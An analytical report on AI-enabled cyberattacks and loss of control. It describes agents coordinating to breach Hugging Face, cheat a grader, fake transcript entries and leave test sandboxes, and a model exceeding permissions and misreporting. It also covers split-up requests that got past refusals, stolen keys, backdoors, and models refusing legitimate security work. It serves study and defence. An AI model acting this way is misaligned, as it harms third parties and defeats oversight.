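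AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so running it would take the memory of at least five gaming cards.

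In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. They used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, also compared the two models on a benchmark of flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

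A broader comparison is less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level, on Epoch AI's combined index, with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
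| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Exploits for Chrome flaws | Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months | Kumari |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's combined index | The frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Kimi K3, which leads GLM-5.2 on Epoch's general index, hasn't closed this gap. British and American government testers found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

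### The disclosures of October 2026

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, lists flaws in PHP, Google's Brotli compression software, the Plex media server and the software-development platform GitLab. The fifth problem was a set of compromised keys at eMudhra, which issues certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

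The PHP flaws caused the most alarm because about 70% of websites reportedly use that programming language. In *Black October*, Sundararajan writes that the AI company Calif found them with OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz with in-house models. Human experts contributed too. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and The Guardian, reports that people had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit.

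Attackers made millions of attempts within hours of the announcement, and Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Far fewer attempts succeeded. The PHP Foundation knew of no successful attacks by 24 October, but two days later the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had taken control of 24 firewalls.

Defenders' use of frontier models to find the PHP flaws is well documented, but much less is known about the attackers. Dream Research found signs that the firewall attackers had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote their exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the public announcement but could not tell how the attacker had learned about them. None of these reports connects an attack to an open-weight model, let alone a compact one. When Hacktron tried to adapt the PHP exploit to new targets,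 frontier models succeeded within hours and the open models it tested failed. This does not establish that the real attackers used a frontier model, since skilled people can do the same work.

Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that the number of newly recorded vulnerabilities is a poor measure of harm, since it can rise just because defenders are finding more.

The events led Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, to reconsider a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had said that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable and which had been available for over a month without much visible damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30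 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period when the whole industry has to change how it maintains software, at great expense.

Lambert is right that nobody has shown a disaster caused by GLM-5.3, but its release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. By the end of August, Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for nearly five months. The absence of a known disaster after GLM-5.3's release may be partly a result of the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary. The events of October are also weak evidence about open models, because defenders using closed models made the most alarming discovery.

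### How much time the restriction bought

Restricted access gave defenders a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August, before criminals could download a model about as good at building exploits. That estimate relies on the Chrome benchmark, and the gap was longer by Epoch AI's broader index. The restriction did less against criminals willing to use a monitored service, because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 within weeks.

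It will probably take longer before someone can run such a model on one gaming card. If hacking ability follows the general lag of about a year, that would happen around spring 2027. This is a rough guess, because compact models are particularly weak at the long, many-step work of finding and exploiting flaws.

Some people think a delay of this length isn't worth much. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that these abilities could no longer be kept from criminals, and the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning the same week. He is right that the restriction could not last, but Anthropic had said from the start that the abilities would spread. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, because developers will be able to fix flaws before releasing a program. They were worried about the period before that,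 when AI can suddenly find many flaws in old software.

How much a few months help depends on how fast people can repair software, and repairs are slow. Calif had built exploits for the PHP flaws by early August, but PHP's developers released the fix only on 21 October, about eleven weeks later. Volunteers did much of the work, and the fix did not at first cover older versions. Users also have to install fixes. Plex fixed its flaws in early August, but in October attackers were still using them to put cryptocurrency miners on people's machines. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that much of the real harm comes from flaws that developers have fixed but many users have not yet patched. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

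In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested this danger by giving GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000, the model produced an attack that could read the files of anyone who visited a web page. The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), and relied partly on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla had already searched its code with Mythos Preview, but a six-month head start had not been enough to fix every serious flaw. Mozilla fixed this one after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

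The restriction also kept the best tool from many defenders. By June Anthropic had approved about 200 organisations, while the volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs mostly had to rely on weaker models or wait for others to find flaws in their code. Claude refused to continue partway through Provos's check of how serious his discovery was, and he noted that an attacker using an altered open-weight model would not face such a refusal. Anthropic's new access levels may help people like him if the company can check applicants quickly enough.

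## Espionage through Claude and attacks run on self-hosted models

Tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, but outsiders learn what attackers have actually done largely from the companies that host models and can read their logs. In November 2025 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Other attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, or on servers carelessly left open to the internet. No provider monitors this use, so there are far fewer records of such attacks, whether or not the attacks themselves are rarer.

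### What Anthropic saw of the espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and named the group GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

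The group had built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People mainly approved each move from one stage to the next.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each small job looked legitimate by itself. The volume of activity over time eventually exposed them. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person can type.

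Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it measured this. In its two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and a person reviews the results for two to twenty minutes, so the human share of working time would be closer to 4% than to the 10 to 20% implied by the estimate. The figure is best read as a rough judgement that people did little of the hands-on work.

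Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its filters for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect such campaigns sooner. The bans stopped the group from using Claude, but Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to victims' systems to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. For organisations already broken into, the warning was probably more useful than the ban.

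Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. It gave no evidence for its claim about the Chinese state and said little about how it connected the accounts. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since victims may want privacy and explaining how the attack was detected would help the next attacker. The basic story is credible because Anthropic would have little reason to invent a crime committed with its own product, but outsiders have only its word for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure.

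### A second report, with more to check

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, covering hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons and other misuse. This time the company published internet addresses, domain names and the names of malicious programs for several cases. In one case, the report describes Russian-speaking spies who broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft's own findings on the same method, published in July, support this account.

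The report also shows how investigators connect accounts. They traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one French advertising agency because the sites shared hosting. In another case, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, led them to someone who was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

By 2026 individuals were working much as GTG-1002 had. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14. Anthropic found no such misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. That could mean the extra safeguards on those models work, or that attackers did not need models that strong.

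### How attackers get past the provider

The activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use Claude. His requests appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners, who paid for them. Members of a criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks. There is now a market in such keys. One group in this market sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model, and also stole its customers' real Anthropic logins.

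Attackers also still benefit from splitting up the work. An Iranian developer of spying software made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller, harmless-looking tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to help at first but complied when the user rephrased the request. In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic admits these failures, but it cannot say what share of misuse it catches because it can count only the cases it finds.

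A provider also sees only its own service. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write most of a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence agency. The finished system runs on local models on the agency's premises, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, he could no longer use Claude for design and programming, but the system was not affected. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built simulation tools that worked offline.

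Misuse of frontier models and misuse of local ones overlap in these cases. The Malian agency used a frontier model for help with the difficult, one-time programming and a local model for the routine work that goes on for years. Anthropic's monitoring could have revealed the project only while the system was being built.

Companies can partly make up for their limited view by sharing what they find. When people working on weapons also used other AI services, Anthropic told the companies that ran them, which could then decide whether to close the accounts.

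### What monitoring costs honest users

To find misuse, a provider has to examine what people write. Anthropic knew that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates and that one of them was applying for a job at a security company. In a case involving Russian drone software, it linked nine accounts to the developers and concluded that eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work, which it could hardly have known without looking at how they were used.

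Few people will object to Anthropic reading the messages of someone who is building an attack drone, but investigators may also read innocent customers' conversations before they find him, and the report doesn't include a figure for how many. Stolen keys make this worse, because the suspicious account may belong to the person whose key was stolen. A model that runs privately on the user's own device avoids this privacy problem, but investigators then can't catch an attacker by reading his messages.

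Monitoring can also hinder the people it is meant to protect. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial models blocked the team's requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

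The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It finished an analysis in hours that it says would normally take days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards. It advised companies to have their own capable model ready before an attack. Few companies own the hardware for GLM-5.2, so most would find it more practical to use a provider that vets security teams in advance.

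### Self-hosted models that anyone can reach

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models at home or at work. By default, only the computer it runs on can use the model. Changing one setting opens the model to the internet, and many people have done this without adding a password.

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, looked for such computers for 293 days with Censys, which scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The total overstates how many are available at any one time, because more than a third were seen only once and about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings.

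Most of these computers run compact models. The largest group, 26%, had models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model versions that the researchers identified used 4 bits per weight. Nearly half the computers offered models that could use tools, so an outsider might get one to run code or open files as well as write text. At least 201 computers, about one in 900, had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. However, the researchers could see only instructions that the software displayed, so they would have missed models that someone had trained not to refuse.

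The scan shows how many models strangers could use but provides almost no evidence of how many strangers used them. Researchers set up decoys to find out.

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec put a fake, unprotected AI service online. An automated attack tool found it, treated it as a real model and sent it the tool's complete instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, under these instructions the model would look for new victims, steal their data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone's permission. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for the computing, and no provider could ban the attacker.

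The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. This count covers all outside traffic, not just attacks by the agent, and most of it came from people and programs checking what was there or trying stolen keys. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a different experiment that drew 113,000 requests in a month. Only 23% of those were attempts to find or exploit AI models, and in the last week there were 175 active attempts to take over the model.

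Symantec's decoy contained no model, so nobody knows how well the agent would have done. Most exposed computers run compact models, which are poor at such long jobs. SentinelLABS expects attackers to use these models for spam, phishing and disinformation, tasks that suit them better. But the tool that Symantec caught also looked for gateways to companies' paid AI accounts, where it might find a frontier model. The security company Sysdig reports that on 12 June 2026 it saw an attacker hijack exposed models and use them to direct an automated hacking tool.

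### PromptLock

PromptLock, the best-known example of malware with its own local model, turned out not to be a crime. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found PromptLock and called it the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money). PromptLock used OpenAI's compact gpt-oss-20b, through Ollama, to write parts of the attack as it ran. OpenAI had released the model only weeks before, and no request went through OpenAI's servers.

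Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock as a prototype and uploaded it to a site that checks files for viruses, where ESET found it. In an announcement listed in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*, the university's engineering school says that language models can carry out complete ransomware attacks by themselves.

PromptLock is therefore evidence that a compact model can take part in such an attack in a laboratory, but not that criminals were using one. ESET found it only because its developers had uploaded the file. If criminals had kept the model on their own server and sent victims only the finished program, investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

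### Why the known cases can't be compared

Nearly all the well-documented cases involve Claude or another hosted model. Some people might conclude that criminals prefer frontier models, or that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. The records can't support either conclusion, because a case has to be noticed before anyone can count it:

known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects

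Suppose attackers misuse hosted models 1,000 times a year and providers catch 20% of these cases, while attackers misuse self-hosted models 5,000 times a year and investigators identify 1%. The public would hear of 200 cases involving hosted models and 50 involving self-hosted ones, even though misuse of self-hosted models was five times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

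Even a victim who discovers an attack usually can't tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face first reported its break-in, it knew in great detail what the agent had done, but not whether the agent ran on a hosted or an open-weight model.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 832 accounts | Accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 to March 2026 | Misuse that Anthropic missed, and all other services |
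| 175,108 computers | Exposed computers running Ollama that SentinelLABS and Censys found | Whether anyone misused them, and all private computers |
| More than 127,000 requests | All outside traffic to Symantec's decoy | How many requests were attacks, and whether they would have worked |
| 113,000 requests in a month | All outside traffic to the decoy that Kaspersky describes | The same |

The first figure comes from Anthropic, which found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigations. A higher number of bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

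There is some evidence that certain attackers want frontier models. They pay for stolen keys to Claude and work hard to avoid bans. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. People who needed only fluent phishing emails would have no reason to do this, but if they ran their own models, nobody would see them.

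On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used. A state agency with its own servers could probably now attempt a campaign like GTG-1002's without any AI company watching. If reports of espionage through Claude became rarer, it would be hard to tell whether spies had given up or switched to self-hosted models.

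### Tampered models and the duties of the user

People who run their own models lose the provider's protection along with its supervision. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that do this. It sorts the dangers into 30 types in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the way people interact with AI. As Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains, the company running the model has to supply the filters, access rules, usage limits and human checks that a hosted service would provide. It also has to watch for newly discovered flaws and new ways of misusing the model, and respond quickly, because attackers learn about them too.

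That is a lot of work, and a small firm that chose a free model to save money may not do it. Both companies sell products to businesses that run open models, so they have some interest in making the job sound manageable. The guidance also warns that compressing or retraining a model can weaken its safeguards.

The most alarming danger to the user is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a compact model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. They then ran the altered model in OpenAI's coding tool. It worked as a coding assistant until the trigger appeared, then leaked the project's passwords. The researchers believe that almost none of the security software that companies use today would detect this.

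Someone who chooses a local model to keep company secrets from an AI provider could lose them to a stranger through a backdoor. The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. A coding agent can read files and use the internet, while a backdoored model that can only write text has few ways to send anything out. ProjectDiscovery made its own backdoor for the experiment, and the report mentions no criminals who have used the same method.

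In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts. This required changing only about 0.02% of the parameters. Files in one older format for storing weights can also hide any program, which runs as soon as the user opens the file.

Digital signatures are the main defence against tampering. NVIDIA, which signs models on its own download site, describes the process. Before publishing a model, the developer's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file. Changing even one weight would change the hash. The developer then signs the complete list of hashes with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the files or the list have changed. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, calls for model signing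 for the same reason that software companies already sign their programs.

A signature would have exposed ProjectDiscovery's model if someone had passed it off as Alibaba's original. It would not help a user who knowingly downloads a stranger's "improved" version, since the stranger can sign that himself. It also doesn't show what the original developer did during training. Testing can't fully solve this problem, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Signatures don't protect other people either, because a criminal who wants a model without refusals will use an unsigned one.

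### Controls that don't depend on the model

Download sites are the closest thing to a checkpoint for open weights. Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model or scan uploads for malicious code, but copies already downloaded stay in use, and the security company F5 warns that such scans are no guarantee. The UK AI Security Institute sees some promise in techniques that trace a model's ancestry or watermark its weights, which could help a site recognise a banned model under a new name. People can get around these techniques with some effort, but the institute thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to build them in.

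Exposed servers are easier to fix, in principle, because their owners gain from closing them. A cloud company can contact its customer or switch the machine off. But many of the servers are in people's homes, and SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16 to 19% of them. Nobody can shut down these machines from one place. Ollama's safe default setting has probably prevented more trouble than any later warning will.

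The organisations under attack can do more. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on a completely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, outdated equipment and deceptive emails, so the usual precautions work whether the attacker runs Claude, GLM or no model. But defenders have less time to respond, because some of the break-ins went from first access to large-scale theft within two or three hours. A security team that looks at its alerts the next morning will be too late. After its own break-in, Hugging Face set up its alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

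Social media companies are in a similar position with propaganda. Anthropic can catch a campaign while its operators are still writing, but can no longer see it once they publish. A platform sees the fake accounts and can remove them without knowing who or what wrote the posts. The French agency's network used more than 250 fake accounts on X just for comments, and most of its nearly 9,000 articles had hardly any readers.

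For weapons, the useful controls are often on materials. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to write polite enquiries in several languages for German-made sensors, to be bought through a Chinese distributor, supposedly for medical research. A local model could have written those emails just as well. The sale still depended on the supplier believing them, and a supplier who checks where goods are going can refuse. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise screen for dangerous sequences. A buyer can still get around these checks by finding a careless supplier, so they work best when all suppliers of a scarce item apply them.

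That leaves the police, who mostly catch criminals through their mistakes and their money. One member of the extortion group that used stolen keys exposed his server's address and several of his passwords, and ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Investigators can follow leads like these without knowing which model he used. They are much less likely to be able to arrest spies who work for a foreign government.

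## The Hugging Face break-in and loss of control

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. The attack is important evidence in the debate about loss of control, which means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. Most of that debate concerns frontier models. Compact models are much less able to cause such an incident, but if one did, no company could shut down every copy.

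### Two months of warnings

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters it uses for customers to measure everything the models could do. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of them the given flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

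The trouble began in May, during training, when agents with similarly impossible tasks left notes for one another on a shared server. By 26 May some had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

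OpenAI says the incident responders did not yet understand how important the notes were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### From 8 to 13 July

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI to study what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July an agent concluded its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some became coordinators and assigned work to hundreds of others.

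On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face account passwords that their owners had left exposed online. The next day agents obtained files from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several places. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

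Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alarm about a separate intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the group. But of 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

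### What the agents were after

The best evidence of the agents' aim is their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Wijk and colleagues conclude from it that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool this check and hoped to find clues in records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

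OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. The agents downloaded private files belonging to a related benchmark, which fits this explanation. However, many of the agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, and METR's explanation is more plausible for them. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet stops an agent from looking them up but does little to stop one that is trying to deceive its grader.

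The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for others, so a desire for a higher individual score can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which had become more common as training went on.

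The evidence does not suggest that the agents were trying to escape human control permanently. All the plans to falsify records that investigators saw targeted the automated scorer rather than a person. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, one of the remaining agents decided to wait and another simply told the group.

### What the investigators could not settle

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and its analyses often took the point of view of the agent being studied. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear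 that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The agents had also altered some of the evidence, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It paid the investigators nothing but gave them computing worth roughly $400,000. They say the report notes any important omissions. Some of the most important questions were outside their remit, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also don't know whether the agents would have managed to cheat on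 the test, because so many stopped at once.

### What a model on one device lacks

The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to join the group, and some agents ran for days. A phone is badly suited to work of this length. At the speed PrismML reports for Bonsai 27B, an iPhone would need about 25 hours and 15 full battery charges to write a million tokens. Compact models also tend to fail at long jobs, and an agent that gives up on an impossible task is safer than one that looks for a way to cheat.

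This protection may not last, because users want models that keep going. Meta, for example, trained Muse Glimmer to finish long tasks, and OpenAI offers its newest frontier model for "your hardest projects" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A compact model may learn to persist before it learns to recognise when it should stop.

A single device also cannot run the number of agents that made the July group effective. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. A phone can run one agent, and a gaming card perhaps several. But agents on many devices, such as the exposed computers that SentinelLABS found, could get around this hardware limit by exchanging messages over the internet.

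A frontier model often works inside its developer's own network. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. Agents with that access might interfere with the tools meant to monitor them. A model on a phone has no special route into the company that made it and can reach only what its owner's phone can reach. That may include private messages and passwords, so a badly behaved assistant could do its owner serious harm, and the possible damage grows as people give assistants more permissions.

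Frontier developers also use their models for AI research. People worry that a model could pass its faults on to its successors or hide them from the researchers who rely on it. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol is a mild example. A compact model on someone's laptop has no such role. This difference is the least likely to disappear, because a developer will normally want its best model for difficult research. A lab might still use small models to grade answers or filter training data, because those jobs have to be cheap.

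### How OpenAI stopped its models

The developer of a frontier model can stop it by shutting down the servers it runs on. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of research models behind the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. The Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (Standart) also mentions a two-week pause in one kind of training for models that OpenAI planned to release.

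On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the attack had ended. The company then paused again, suspending training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

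During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI decided to train these models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

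OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety always involves a trade-off. The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so the decision delayed a new flagship by only a few weeks.

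These cases show that a developer can stop its own model once it knows there is a problem and is willing to act. In June, however, OpenAI had an alarm and let the test continue. Finding every copy of a model can also be hard, even inside one company. On 29 July, six days after reporting the shutdown, OpenAI found another version of the research model still in use. Outsiders can't easily check a pause either. OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed.

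Control also depends on everyone who tests a model. In August, UK AISI had to notify GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after agents in one of its tests acted maliciously there. It is arranging for METR to review the incident. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published on 13 November 2026, describes three more events in October. They happened during tests that involved the company Trajectory Labs and were meant to check whether models behave as people intend. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch staff, but did not get any private data. The harm was minor, but the events took place three months after the Hugging Face attack, when people in the field already knew that agents could leave a test.

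### Copies that nobody can switch off

If the agents in the July attack had been running on downloaded weights, no developer could have ended the attack by shutting down its servers, because only the owner or host of each copy could have stopped that copy.

Small models are also easier to copy. The table shows how long the 4-bit weights of three models and the 1-bit weights of Bonsai would take to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

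| Model | Size of weights | Download time | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 3.9 GB | 5 minutes | A recent iPhone |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.5 GB | 23 minutes | One gaming card |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 8 hours | About 12 gaming cards |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | About 44 gaming cards |

An agent that tried to spread copies of Kimi K3 would need to take over expensive servers, whose owners would probably notice the loss of computing power. Copies of Bonsai could fit on a huge number of ordinary machines, including home computers, where a slowdown may attract no attention.

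To spread without help, a model would also have to break into those machines, install itself and keep running. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best frontier models' success rate on simplified tests of these self-replication skills had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. It also reported that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. There seem to be no published results for compact models.

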